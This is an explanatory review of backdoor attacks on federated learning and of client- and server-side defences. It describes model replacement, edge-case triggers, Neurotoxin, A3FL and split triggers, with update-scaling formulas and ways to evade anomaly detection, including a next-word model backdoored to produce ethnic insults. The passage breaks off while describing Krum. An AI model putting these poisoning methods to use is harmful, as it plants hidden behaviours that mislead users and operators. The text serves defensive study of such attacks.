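# Backdoor attacks on federated learning and the cleaning of client data before local training

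## Federated learning, backdoors and the points where a defence can act

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with their many owners. A phone company can use it to improve a keyboard's word suggestions without collecting what people type, and a group of hospitals can train a diagnostic model without exchanging patient records. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term at Google. By 2019, Google was using the method in its Gboard keyboard and Apple was using it in the software that recognises the phrase "Hey Siri" (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019, *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*).

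The data owners are called clients, and the party that coordinates them is called the server. The server never sees the training examples. This helps protect privacy, but it also makes room for a backdoor attack, in which someone teaches the shared model a hidden behaviour through data that nobody else can inspect.

### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds. The server first selects some clients, such as phones that are charging, idle and on free wi-fi. It sends them a training program and the current model's parameters, which are a long list of numbers. Each client runs the program on its own data, usually with stochastic gradient descent, which takes a small batch of examples, works out which change to the parameters would reduce the model's errors on them, makes a small step in that direction and moves on to the next batch. The client then returns an update, the change that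 local training made to the parameters. The server combines the updates, applies the result to the shared model and starts again with a new selection of clients. Avent and colleagues estimate that a model trained on phones takes 500 to 10,000 rounds.

The standard rule for combining is federated averaging, or FedAvg, which McMahan and colleagues proposed in the same paper of 2016 and which Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025), in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, still list as the most widely used. The new model is the average of the clients' models, weighted by their amounts of data:

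$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

Here $w_{t+1}^{k}$ is client $k$'s model after local training, $n_k$ is the number of examples on that client, and $n$ is the total number of examples across the $K$ clients in the round.

For example, a model might have a single parameter, currently 2.0, and three clients with 600, 300 and 100 examples. After local training, the clients' values are 2.1, 2.4 and 1.0. The new shared value is the average weighted by number of examples, 0.6 × 2.1 + 0.3 × 2.4 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 2.08. Averaging the changes (+0.1, +0.4 and −1.0) with the same weights gives +0.08, which again brings the parameter to 2.08, so researchers use "averaging models" and "averaging updates" interchangeably.

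The smallest client pulled hard against the other two but had little effect because its weight was small. This weighting offers little protection, because the server doesn't check the number of examples each client reports. If the same client claims 900 examples, its weight rises to one half and the new value drops to 1.6. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, identify this kind of false reporting as a weakness of weighting by dataset size.

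### Who the clients are, and what the server sees of them

Examples are independent and identically distributed (IID) when each is a separate random draw from the same source. If federated data were IID, every client would hold a fair sample of the whole pool. Real federated data are mostly non-IID, and Avent and colleagues distinguish several ways this happens. Labels can differ in frequency, since a client in Australia has photographs of kangaroos and most others have none. The same label can cover things that look different, such as parked cars that are covered in snow in only one region. Two people may attach different labels to the same sentence. Some clients hold far more data than others. Researchers have mostly imitated this variety by dividing a public dataset unevenly by label, which reproduces only part of it.

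An unusual update may come from a malicious client, but an honest client with unusual data also returns one, which makes attacks harder to detect. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues reviewed more than 200 papers and list non-IID data among the conditions that weaken robust aggregation, the server rules that drop, limit or reweight updates to reduce the effect of malicious ones.

Federations also differ greatly in size. A cross-device federation trains on phones or other small devices, up to ten billion in Avent and colleagues' estimate, of which perhaps 50 to 5,000 take part in a given round. Most devices take part at most once, and the server cannot select a particular one. A cross-silo federation joins organisations such as hospitals or banks, typically between 2 and 100, which the server can identify individually and which can contribute to every round. An attacker who controls a single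 client may have no influence among thousands of phones but a great deal among five hospitals.

An update can reveal information about a user's data even when the raw data is not shared. McMahan and colleagues mention a simple word-counting model whose update would show exactly which words a user had entered. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that prevents this by showing the server only the sum of the updates. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016) starts from the observation that averaging requires only this sum.

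For example, each of the three clients above multiplies its change by its number of examples, which gives 60, 120 and −100. The server needs only the sum of these, 80, and the total number of examples, 1,000, to calculate the average change of +0.08. Before sending anything, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its figure and the other subtracts. If the secrets are 500, 200 and 70, the clients might send 360, −310 and 30. The server can't tell from any one of these what the client computed, but the three still add up to 80.

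The real protocol does this for every parameter at once, using whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit so that the masked values look random. According to *Federated Learning with Autotuned Communication-Efficient Secure Aggregation* (2019), it still works if up to a third of the devices drop out midway. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019) describes a production system in which secure aggregation is optional and limited to groups of some hundreds of users, because the server's computation grows with the square of the group's size. When secure aggregation is used, the server cannot single out a suspicious update because it receives each update only in masked form.

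### A traffic-sign classifier with a backdoor

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour of a trained model. The model responds normally to ordinary inputs but gives the attacker's chosen answer when the input contains a trigger. The trigger can be a pattern, a phrase or a natural feature, such as a car's unusual colour.

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gives the example that many later papers repeat. Its model sorted American traffic signs into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. The researchers added copies of some stop-sign photographs to the training data, with a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note at the bottom of the sign, and labelled these copies as speed-limit signs. The yellow square is the trigger, and "speed limit" is the target class, the label that the attacker wants the model to give. The trained model classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square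 as speed-limit signs. When the researchers stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

That experiment concerned a customer who outsources all of the training. In federated learning, the attacker usually controls only some of the clients, so the backdoor has to survive averaging with updates from clients whose training data contains no yellow squares.

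Two measures describe how well an attack has worked:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{triggered test inputs that the model assigns to the target class}}{\text{all triggered test inputs}}$$

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \frac{\text{ordinary test inputs that the model classifies correctly}}{\text{all ordinary test inputs}}$$

Nguyen and colleagues call clean accuracy "main task accuracy". The attacker wants a high attack success rate but also high clean accuracy, because a model that performs badly on ordinary inputs will not be deployed. The defender wants to lower the attack success rate without losing clean accuracy.

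An ordinary accuracy test measures only clean accuracy. Gu and colleagues' honestly trained model scored 90.0% on unmarked signs, averaged over the classes, and the model with the yellow-square backdoor scored 89.3%. On a test of 1,000 photographs, that is a difference of seven answers. The choice of test photographs typically shifts such a score by about one percentage point, so a gap this small is no reason for suspicion. Even if five marked stop signs were included by accident, the backdoored model would make only four or five more errors, lowering its score by at most half a percentage point.

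A tester who checked speed-limit signs separately could have noticed that accuracy fell from 88.3% to 82.9%, or to 76.3% when the trigger was a picture of a bomb. But noticing the drop requires an honestly trained model of the same design for comparison, which a customer who has outsourced the training does not have. A backdoor also does not always lower accuracy. With a flower as the trigger, average clean accuracy was 90.2%, slightly above the honest model's. Avent and colleagues warned that in a federation neither the accuracy of the shared model nor the accuracy on each client may be enough to reveal a backdoor.

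### Three cases that the literature runs together

Suppose that several vehicle fleets train the sign classifier jointly. A backdoor can enter through one of them in three ways.

In data poisoning by a malicious client, the fleet's operator tampers only with the data. It pastes yellow squares onto its photographs, changes the labels, and runs the prescribed training program. The server then receives an update that was computed correctly from poisoned examples.

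A malicious operator who controls the client's software can also change the training program, or alter the update just before sending it, to target the parameters it wants directly. Researchers call this model poisoning. Attackers often combine it with data poisoning. Nguyen and colleagues report that attackers rarely use data poisoning alone, because averaging cancels most of its effect and the backdoor soon fades from the model.

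Alternatively, the operator may be honest, but somebody else, such as a contractor who labels the images, may have contaminated its photographs. Avent and colleagues allow for such an attacker, who can influence how data are collected at the edge of the system but cannot alter the updates directly.

Common definitions hardly cover the honest client whose data has been poisoned. Nguyen and colleagues divide clients into benign ones and malicious ones controlled by an adversary, and they assume that in data poisoning the adversary fully controls data collection on the compromised clients. *FL-PBM* (Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues, 2026) likewise attributes backdoors mainly to malicious clients that put poisoned samples into their own datasets, although its filter has to run on those same clients. *SCRUB-FL* (2026), which also looks for suspicious examples on the client, uses notation in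 which a poisoned dataset is a malicious client's dataset.

Whether a defender can rely on data cleaning depends on whether the fleet's operator is honest. An honest operator has good reason to filter its photographs, but a malicious one will run the filter faithfully only if something prevents it from altering the software. If the operator can write its own update, cleaning the photographs doesn't help, because they no longer determine what the server receives.

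Model poisoning can achieve anything data poisoning can, because data poisoning always ends in a poisoned update. In 2019, Avent and colleagues conjectured that model poisoning was strictly stronger, but they knew of no formal result. They also thought that far more clients might be open to data poisoning than to model poisoning, especially in cross-device federations. A defence that stops only data poisoning could therefore still be worth having if data poisoning is the more common attack.

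### Where a defence can act

On its way into the shared model a backdoor passes four points at which a defence can intervene.

In client-side sanitisation, the client searches its data for suspicious examples before local training and removes or alters them. Wehbi and colleagues, for instance, discard the most suspicious images and blur the doubtful ones, hoping that the blur makes the trigger ineffective.

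During local training, the client can change how the model learns so that it links the yellow square to the speed-limit label only weakly or not at all. Some defences act at more than one point. *SCRUB-FL*, for example, combines detecting suspicious examples with unlearning, which is further training meant to erase an association the model has already learned.

When the updates arrive, the server can apply robust aggregation. After training, whoever holds the model can try to find and repair the damage, for example by pruning neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs and may serve only the backdoor.

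Each point gives a defence different evidence. A filter on the client can examine the photographs themselves, but only those from one fleet. The server receives only parameters, which it can compare across all the fleets if secure aggregation is off. Pruning the finished model requires clean sample data that represent the whole federation, which the server may not have.

Names for these points vary, and "pre-" can refer to different stages. Wehbi and colleagues divide defences into pre-training, in-training and post-training, and count robust aggregation as in-training. Nguyen and colleagues classify defences by when they act relative to averaging, so a "pre-aggregation" defence in their survey removes bad updates after the clients have finished training.

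In 2019 Avent and colleagues judged that neither data sanitisation nor pruning worked directly in federated settings, because both generally needed access to the clients' data or similar data. Client-side sanitisation avoids this problem by sending the filter to the clients. This requires a way to ensure that the filter runs, and Wehbi and colleagues rely on a trusted execution environment, a hardware-protected part of the processor whose code the device's owner cannot alter.

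Researchers disagree about which of these points to focus on. Those who favour the server argue that it is the only party the defender controls, and that it can limit each client's effect on the model regardless of what happened on the client. Critics reply that the server has too little information to detect attacks, since non-IID data make honest updates look unusual, careful attackers disguise their updates as normal, and secure aggregation hides individual updates. Advocates of client-side sanitisation want to catch poisoned examples before they affect any update, on the client, which is the only place where the examples are visible.

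## How malicious clients plant a backdoor

### Poisoned data and the attacker's objective

The simplest attack changes the client's training data but not its training software. In the traffic-sign example, a dishonest fleet operator mixes photographs of marked, mislabelled stop signs with its ordinary photographs, and the prescribed program trains on all of them. Most batches contain both ordinary and triggered images, so the training steps move the parameters towards a model that classifies both as the operator wants. The server then averages the resulting update with those from other clients as usual.

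The ordinary photographs are a necessary part of the attack, because a model that trained on nothing but marked stop signs could learn to answer "speed limit" to everything. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *DBA*, write the attacker's two aims as a single objective. They state it in probabilities. In terms of the loss $\ell$, the measure of error that training reduces, it reads:

$$\min_{w}\; \sum_{(x,y)\in D_{\text{clean}}} \ell(w; x, y) \;+\; \sum_{(x,y)\in D_{\text{poisoned}}} \ell(w; R(x), \tau)$$

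Here $R(x)$ is the input $x$ with the trigger added, and $\tau$ is the target class. A low first sum means high clean accuracy, and a low second sum means a high attack success rate. The share of poisoned examples sets the balance between clean accuracy and attack success. Xie and colleagues poisoned 20 examples in each batch of 64 for handwritten digits but 5 in 64 for small colour photographs, and warn that too large a share makes the model useless.

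An attack counts as successful if the backdoor works in the shared model after averaging, since that is the model people will use. But the attacker can train only its own copy. In most later work on these attacks, researchers look for ways to carry a backdoor from the attacker's copy into the shared model and keep it there.

### Why averaging weakens a single attacker

With ten clients that hold equal amounts of data, the averaging rule becomes

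$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10}\left(w_{t+1}^{k} - w_t\right)$$

so each client's change counts for one tenth. Suppose that a parameter stands at 2.0 and the backdoor needs it to be 2.3. The attacker's local training gets it there, and the attacker returns a change of +0.3. If the changes from the other nine clients cancel out, the shared value moves only to 2.03. In the next round the server may not select the attacker at all, and honest training may push the parameter back. Where the server picks ten of 100 clients in each round, a single attacker takes part in one round in ten on average.

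Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, used data poisoning as their baseline and found it weak for these reasons.

That finding doesn't hold everywhere. In *SoK*, a review of backdoors planted by several clients together, Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) ran experiments in which four of 100 clients were malicious and none enlarged its update. The attack lasted 200 rounds, so about 80 of the 2,000 updates were malicious. In a calibration run on two easy image datasets, handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing, the attackers reached a 90% attack success rate with no more local training than the honest clients. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny colour photographs in ten classes, they fell short of 90% even with three times as much training. A few attackers can apparently plant a backdoor with poisoned data alone if the task is easy and they send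 enough updates.

### Model replacement

An attacker who may get only one turn needs something stronger. Bagdasaryan and colleagues proposed model replacement, a form of model poisoning. The attacker first trains a complete model $X$ that does the ordinary job well and also contains the backdoor. It then works out what it has to submit for the average to come out as $X$. If the tenth of the ten clients is malicious and submits $\tilde{w}$, the attacker wants

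$$X = w_t + \frac{1}{10}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{9}\left(w_{t+1}^{k} - w_t\right) + \left(\tilde{w} - w_t\right)\right]$$

Solving for the submission gives

$$\tilde{w} = w_t + 10\,(X - w_t) - \sum_{k=1}^{9}\left(w_{t+1}^{k} - w_t\right)$$

The attacker cannot know the last sum, which depends on nine other clients' private data. But once the shared model is nearly finished, honest clients pull it in different directions and their changes add up to almost nothing. Dropping the sum leaves

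$$\tilde{w} \approx w_t + 10\,(X - w_t)$$

The attacker multiplies its change by ten to cancel the server's division by ten. In the example above, the attacker submits +3.0 instead of +0.3, and the shared parameter becomes 2.3. If the honest changes add up to −0.2 rather than zero, it becomes 2.28.

When clients hold different amounts of data, the attacker multiplies its update by the total number of examples in the round divided by its own number of examples (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020, *Attack of the Tails*). A client with 100 of 1,000 examples needs a factor of 10. If it falsely claims to have 900, the total rises to 1,800 and the factor drops to 2, so lying about the dataset greatly reduces how much the attacker must enlarge its update.

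The factor also depends on how far the server moves the shared model towards the average. Bagdasaryan and colleagues give it as $n/\eta$, where $n$ is the total number of clients and $\eta$ is the server's learning rate. In their image experiments, the server picked ten of 100 clients per round with $\eta = 1$. Under their formula, this moves the model only a tenth of the way to the average, so the attacker needed a factor of 100 rather than 10. Smaller factors replace the model only in part, but they still produced high attack success rates.

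In the image experiments, which used CIFAR-10, the attacker wanted the model to classify certain cars as birds: green cars, cars with racing stripes, or cars in front of a vertically striped wall. One malicious client, selected in one round, immediately raised the attack success rate to almost 100% without reducing accuracy on ordinary images. The rate then declined gradually. A single round of data poisoning failed to plant the backdoor. In a longer attack, an attacker who controlled 1% of the clients achieved as much as data poisoning did with 20%.

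The second task was to predict the next word in Reddit posts, with 83,293 users as clients. The attacker wanted the model to suggest "delicious" after "pasta from Astoria is", for instance. Using model replacement, an attacker with 0.01% of the clients, or about eight, reached an average attack success rate of 50%. Data poisoning would need far more clients, though the exact number is unclear because the paper's introduction gives 400 and its results section gives 2.5%, or about 2,000.

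These results showed that one client can be enough, but the image results are based on few photographs. CIFAR-10 contains 12 to 30 photographs of each kind of car. The researchers gave all but three of each kind to the attacker and none to the honest clients, then tested the backdoor on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of the three held back. They report that the attack also succeeds when honest clients have similar pictures, although the backdoor then fades faster.

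A backdoor also lasts much longer if it is planted near the end of training, when honest clients' changes to the model mostly cancel out. Early in training, honest clients make large, similar changes that quickly overwrite a backdoor.

An update enlarged a hundredfold is easy to notice, and a server can counter it with norm clipping, which shrinks any update above a set size. Bagdasaryan and colleagues expected defences of this kind and added a term to the attacker's loss:

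$$\ell_{\text{attacker}} = \alpha\,\ell_{\text{class}} + (1-\alpha)\,\ell_{\text{anomaly}}$$

The first term covers both the ordinary task and the backdoor. The second measures how unusual the submitted model would look to the server's detector. A smaller $\alpha$ makes the model less conspicuous but usually weakens the backdoor. Later attacks were designed to depend less on size.

### Rare inputs as triggers

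A backdoor fades when honest clients' training contradicts it. Wang and colleagues therefore chose inputs that honest clients rarely have. They call a set of labelled examples "edge-case" if ordinary data would produce each input with a probability of at most $p$, for some small $p$ above zero. They exclude a probability of zero because inputs wholly outside the normal range are easier to detect.

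Researchers created backdoor training data by giving false labels to genuine photographs, digits and tweets. For CIFAR-10, they collected photographs of Southwest Airlines planes and labelled them "truck". The dataset has an aeroplane class, but it contains no Southwest planes. For digit recognition, they took sevens from old Swedish church records, in handwriting unfamiliar to the model, and labelled them as ones. For a model that classifies the sentiment of tweets, they labelled favourable tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos as negative.

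In the simplest version of the attack, the malicious client mixes these rare examples with ordinary ones and trains as prescribed. In a second version, it also keeps its model within a set distance of the shared model so that the update doesn't look too large, and in a third it adds model replacement. Across five image and text tasks, 0.5 to 1% of the clients were enough to plant the backdoor. Even the data-only version worked with the right mixture, but the attack was weak when the dataset contained too few rare examples or only rare examples. The researchers suggest that data poisoning had disappointed in earlier studies because those attacks used too few rare examples.

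The method works best when honest clients don't have the same inputs. When the researchers gave honest clients some of the rare examples with correct labels, the attack weakened on all five tasks, and it weakened further as the honest clients' share of those examples grew. It was still fairly strong when the examples were split evenly between honest clients and the attacker. The backdoor also affects only a narrow set of inputs, since one for Southwest planes does not change how the model classifies other planes. *Attack of the Tails* also gives mathematical arguments that such backdoors are hard to detect. The researchers expect the harm to fall mainly on small groups, such as people whose handwriting or dress is uncommon in the training data.

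### Backdoors that outlast the attacker

An attacker with a few compromised phones cannot count on taking part in training until the model is released. *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda et al., 2022) explains why a backdoor fades after the attacker stops taking part, using a toy case in which the whole backdoor sits in one parameter. Honest clients keep updating the model, and if the ordinary task uses that parameter, one of their updates will eventually overwrite the attacker's value. The chance that the value survives falls with every round.

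In a round of honest training, most of the total change falls on a small fraction of the parameters. An attacker can estimate which ones these are from the previous round's change to the shared model and avoid changing them in its own training. The backdoor then ends up in parameters that honest clients rarely change.

The main experiment simulated next-word prediction with 8,000 devices, ten of which took part in each round, and a server that clipped large updates. The backdoor made the model complete phrases about people of a given nationality or skin colour with insults. After the attacker stopped, the attack success rate of an ordinary backdoor fell below 50% within 11 rounds and to zero within 24. With the Neurotoxin method, it stayed above 50% for 67 rounds and above zero for more than 170. The difference was largest for triggers made of common words, which honest clients' data overwrite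 fastest. When the trigger was a single common word, the ordinary backdoor lasted 32 rounds and the Neurotoxin one 122.

Zhang and colleagues used the same poisoned examples in both cases and changed only how the attacker computes its update, by adding one line of code. The method works best when the attacker avoids only a small share of the parameters, around 1%. If it avoids more, the backdoor becomes too hard to learn. There is little independent support for the method so far. When Lian and colleagues adapted it to their image experiments, it performed worse than an ordinary single attacker, though they caution that their version may fall short of the tuned original.

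### Triggers fitted to the shared model

In all the attacks above, the attacker picks the trigger. An attacker can instead use an algorithm to search for a trigger that the model learns easily. Early attacks ran this search on the attacker's own copy of the model, and the resulting triggers often failed in the shared model. *A3FL* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) shows this for an attack named CerP, whose success rate was 100% on the local model but far lower after averaging.

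Their own attack, A3FL, tries to prepare the trigger for what other clients and the server will do to the model. The attacker cannot predict this, because it sees neither the honest clients' data nor the server's defences. It simulates a bad case instead: it takes a copy of the shared model and trains it to label triggered inputs correctly, as a defender who knew the trigger might do. Then it adjusts the trigger until it works on both the current model and this hardened copy. In symbols, with $R_\delta(x)$ for the input $x$ carrying the pattern $\delta$:

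$$\delta^{*} = \arg\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\ell\big(w_t; R_\delta(x), \tau\big) + \lambda\,\ell\big(w'_t; R_\delta(x), \tau\big)\right]$$

$$\text{where}\quad w'_t = \arg\min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\ell\big(w; R_\delta(x), y\big)\right]$$

The shared model is $w_t$ and the hardened copy is $w'_t$. The first line optimizes the pattern so that both models predict the target class $\tau$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the hardened copy. The second line trains the copy to predict the true label $y$ even when the pattern is present. The attacker alternates between these two steps, then adds the finished pattern to part of its local data and trains on the result.

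A real server couldn't train against the trigger in this way, because its operator doesn't know the trigger. The hardened copy is therefore a stand-in for future changes, as the researchers acknowledge. They report that A3FL beat four earlier attacks under about a dozen defences, in some cases by a factor of ten, and that its backdoors lasted longer.

### Splitting a trigger among several clients

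An attacker who controls several clients can split a trigger among them. Xie and colleagues gave each of four malicious clients one bar of a trigger made of four small bars. They called this a distributed backdoor attack, or DBA. No client trained on the complete trigger, but the shared model responded to it more strongly than to any single bar. On handwritten digits, the complete trigger still had an attack success rate of 89% fifty rounds after the attack, compared with 21% for a single attacker who had used the whole trigger.

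This comparison was unequal, however. The researchers matched the number of altered pixels to within 4%, but the four clients submitted four enlarged updates, in rounds 12, 14, 16 and 18, while the single attacker submitted only one, in round 18. The difference in results might have come from splitting the trigger or from attacking four times.

None of the 19 studies of distributed backdoors that Lian and colleagues reviewed had separated the two explanations, because none compared a split trigger with the complete trigger used by the same attackers. Lian and colleagues made this comparison in 875 training runs, 20 of which apparently did not finish. One arm had a single attacker with the complete trigger, a second had four attackers who each used the complete trigger, and a third had four attackers with one piece each. All arms shared the same honest clients, data and sequence of selected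 clients, so the difference between the first two arms measures the effect of extra attackers and the difference between the last two measures the effect of splitting.

Most of the attack's strength came from the extra attackers, who raised the success rate in every run of every configuration, by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed the rate by between −16.5 and +18.5 points once the researchers had tuned the split and unsplit attacks equally. The researchers also repeated the original one-shot attack on CIFAR-10. A hundred rounds later, the success rate was 8.5 points higher for four clients with pieces of the trigger than for one attacker who had injected once, as Xie and colleagues had found. But it was 22.8 points higher for four clients with the complete trigger than for that attacker, and a single client that injected four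 times came within 6.1 points of the four with the complete trigger.

Whether splitting the trigger helped depended on where the pieces were placed. With the bars close together, as in the original attack, the split trigger did worse than the complete one on CIFAR-10 after 100 honest rounds, by 9.6 points in one network and 16.5 in another. With the same bars in the four corners of the image, it did better by 16.6 and 10.0 points. Splitting also made each piece work partly as a trigger on its own. A model trained on pieces responded to its most effective single piece at a median of 86% of the rate for the full trigger, compared with 19% for a model trained on the complete pattern.

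The effect of adding attackers is large and consistent enough to settle the main question for image patches under FedAvg, the only setting these experiments covered. The layout result is less certain because the researchers added the corner tests after seeing their main results and ran each configuration only five times. Moving the bars to the corners also changed both the distance between them and their position in the image.

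### What each attack leaves in the client's data

A data filter on the client can act only on the examples it finds there. Attacks differ in how much such a filter can do against them, and these differences have little to do with how strong the attacks are.

| Attack | Poisoned examples on the client | What else the attacker changes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain data poisoning | Copies with the complete trigger and a false label | Nothing |
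| Split trigger, Xie and colleagues | Copies with one piece of the trigger and a false label | The size of the update, in the one-shot version |
| Rare inputs, Wang and colleagues | Genuine, unaltered inputs with a false label | Nothing in the data-only version; otherwise the training and sometimes the size of the update |
| Model replacement, Bagdasaryan and colleagues | Genuine photographs with a false label, or text that ends in the trigger sentence and the attacker's word | The training and the size of the update |
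| Neurotoxin | The same as in the attack it strengthens | Which parameters the training may alter |
| A3FL | Copies with a computed pattern and a false label | The trigger, computed anew for the current shared model |

Plain data poisoning leaves the most evidence for a filter to detect, because the same mark recurs on many images with the same wrong label. A split trigger leaves a smaller mark, and no single client holds the whole pattern. The rare-input attack adds no mark, so the filter would have to detect that a picture of a plane is wrongly labelled "truck", on a client where most unusual pictures may be labelled correctly.

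Some poisoned examples may not exist yet when the filter runs. A3FL computes its pattern only after the client receives the current model, so a filter applied to the stored photographs before then would have scanned only ordinary ones. In model replacement, the attacker's program swaps backdoor examples into each batch during training, so they don't have to be in the dataset that a filter scans.

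Lian and colleagues sorted their 19 studies by how the attack works. Twelve attacks poison only local data, six poison data and manipulate updates, and one manipulates only updates. The count of twelve is somewhat high, since it includes the original split-trigger attack, whose one-shot version also multiplies its updates by 100. Still, 18 of the 19 attacks use poisoned examples at some stage. The exception is CollaPois, in which the malicious clients share a model that already contains the backdoor, so their own datasets can be clean.

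## The case for stopping backdoors at the server

The operator of a federation controls the server but not the clients. A defence on the server therefore keeps working when a malicious client has replaced its training program, and honest clients need no new software or hardware. In *FLTrust*, Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020) required that a defence not add to clients' workload, because many clients are weak devices.

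The server is also the only place every attack must pass through. Whether an attacker pastes yellow squares onto photographs or rewrites parameters directly, the change reaches the shared model as an update. A rule that limits updates therefore works the same way whether a fleet's operator is dishonest or a contractor has mislabelled the fleet's photographs. It also applies to triggers like A3FL's, which a scan of the stored data would miss.

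Advocates can add that the weakness lies in the server's averaging of client updates. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that no weighted average withstands even one malicious client. The proof uses the same calculation as model replacement, in which an attacker who knows the other clients' updates can set the average to any value. The server can block this attack by combining the updates differently, and most of the proposals below are candidate methods for doing so. The literature on these methods calls a client "Byzantine" if it may send anything, whether through malice or a fault.

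### Five updates, one of them malicious

A small example shows what the rules do. The model has two parameters. The ordinary task depends on the first, and the backdoor needs a large increase in the second. Five clients return these changes:

| Client | First parameter | Second parameter |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| B | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| D | 1.0 | −0.3 |
| E (malicious) | 3.0 | 4.0 |

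The four honest updates average (1.0, 0.0), which would leave the second parameter unchanged. Including E with equal weight changes the average to (1.4, 0.8), so one client in five has raised that parameter by 0.8.

### Limiting the length of each update

The simplest remedy is norm clipping. The norm of an update is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The server sets a bound $M$ and shortens any longer update $\Delta_k$ to that length without changing its direction:

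$$\bar{\Delta}_k = \frac{\Delta_k}{\max\left(1,\; \lVert\Delta_k\rVert / M\right)}$$

Client E's update has length 5. With $M = 1.25$, the server divides it by 4, which gives (0.75, 1.0). The honest updates have lengths between 0.81 and 1.20, so they stay as they are. The new average is (0.95, 0.20).

The server can clip updates without working out which clients are malicious. With $n$ equally weighted clients, no single client can contribute more than $M/n$ to the average, here 0.25, whatever it did to its data or software. The method assumes that attackers make up a small share of the clients in each round, since their contributions add up. It also assumes that honest updates are short enough to fit within a tight bound.

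In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) tested the idea on handwritten digits from 3,383 people, each acting as one client with about 100 images. Thirty clients took part in each round. The attacker wanted the model to classify sevens by certain writers as ones. Honest clients could hold correctly labelled examples of those sevens, unlike in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' main image tests. The attacker also knew the bound $M$ and trained its model to stay just within it.

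In most rounds, 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2. With one attacker in every round, a bound of 3 largely stopped the backdoor and had almost no effect on ordinary accuracy, but a bound of 5 did not stop it. The server then added a small random number to every parameter, which weakened the backdoor further with little loss of accuracy. This technique comes from differential privacy, a formal guarantee that a model reveals almost nothing about any one participant. The guarantee usually requires a lot of noise, so Sun and colleagues call their lighter version "weak" differential privacy. They offer no method for choosing the bound or the amount of noise, and they expect that better attacks within the bound might exist.

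Other tests support clipping less consistently. In *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020), a clipping bound of 10 cut attack success on CIFAR-10 from 90% to 26% without reducing accuracy on the ordinary task, and a bound of 5 with added noise cut it to 16%. On Reddit comments, clipping left attack success at 60 to 70% for three backdoors. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that the bounds and noise levels that defeated their attack also greatly reduced accuracy on the ordinary task. At milder settings, the attack worked if the attacker controlled 50 of the 1,000 participants in a round.

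Text models can be especially hard to protect by clipping. An attacker can confine the backdoor to the embeddings of rare words, the lists of numbers by which the model represents them, so that the update changes very little. *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022) tested the tightest clipping bound that did not harm ordinary performance. The backdoor took somewhat longer to learn but ended up almost as strong as without clipping.

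### Taking the middle value

A server can also treat each parameter separately and disregard extreme values. The coordinate-wise median sorts the clients' values for a parameter and takes the middle one. For the first parameter the sorted values are 0.8, 1.0, 1.0, 1.2 and 3.0, and for the second they are −0.3, 0.0, 0.1, 0.2 and 4.0. The result is (1.0, 0.1), a combination that none of the clients sent. If E had sent 4,000 instead of 4.0, the result would have been the same.

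The trimmed mean drops a fixed number of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. Dropping one at each end gives (1.07, 0.10).

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, worked out how much accuracy these rules give up. With $m$ clients, $n$ examples on each, and a malicious share $\alpha$ below one half, the error in the learned parameters under the trimmed mean is of the order of

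$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nm}}$$

The first term is the damage that attackers can do, and the second is the ordinary error from having limited data. With 1,000 clients, 100 examples each and 5% attackers, the terms are 0.005 and about 0.003 before constants. The median adds a further term of $1/n$. Yin and colleagues also proved that, for a class of well-behaved problems, no rule can beat the rate given by the first two terms. This is probably the strongest theoretical support for the server-side view, because under the stated conditions attackers can do only limited harm and the server could not do better by any other means.

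The conditions are demanding, though. Honest clients must outnumber the attackers, and all honest data must come from the same distribution, which rules out non-IID data. Unlike the median, the trimmed mean also needs an upper limit on the number of attackers, because the server must trim at least their share of the values from each end. Both rules need honest gradients whose individual entries are not too skewed or prone to extremes. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) points out that without this last assumption, the attackers' contribution to the error can grow with the square root of the number of parameters, which is a factor of 1,000 for a model with a million parameters.

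Yin and colleagues split a set of handwritten digits evenly at random among 40 machines, two of which trained on false labels, with zeros marked as nines, ones as eights and so on. Without an attack, a simple classifier scored 88.0%. Under attack, it scored 76.8% when the server averaged as usual, 87.2% with the median and 86.9% with the trimmed mean. But this attack was meant to make the model worse in general, whereas a backdoor leaves ordinary accuracy almost unchanged.

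### Choosing the update with the closest neighbours

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed, keeps one client's update whole and discards the rest. The server assumes that at most $f$ of the $n$ clients are malicious and gives each update a score:

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N(i)} \lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_j \rVert^2$$

$N(i)$ contains the $n - f - 2$ other updates closest to update $i$. The update with the lowest score becomes the new shared update.

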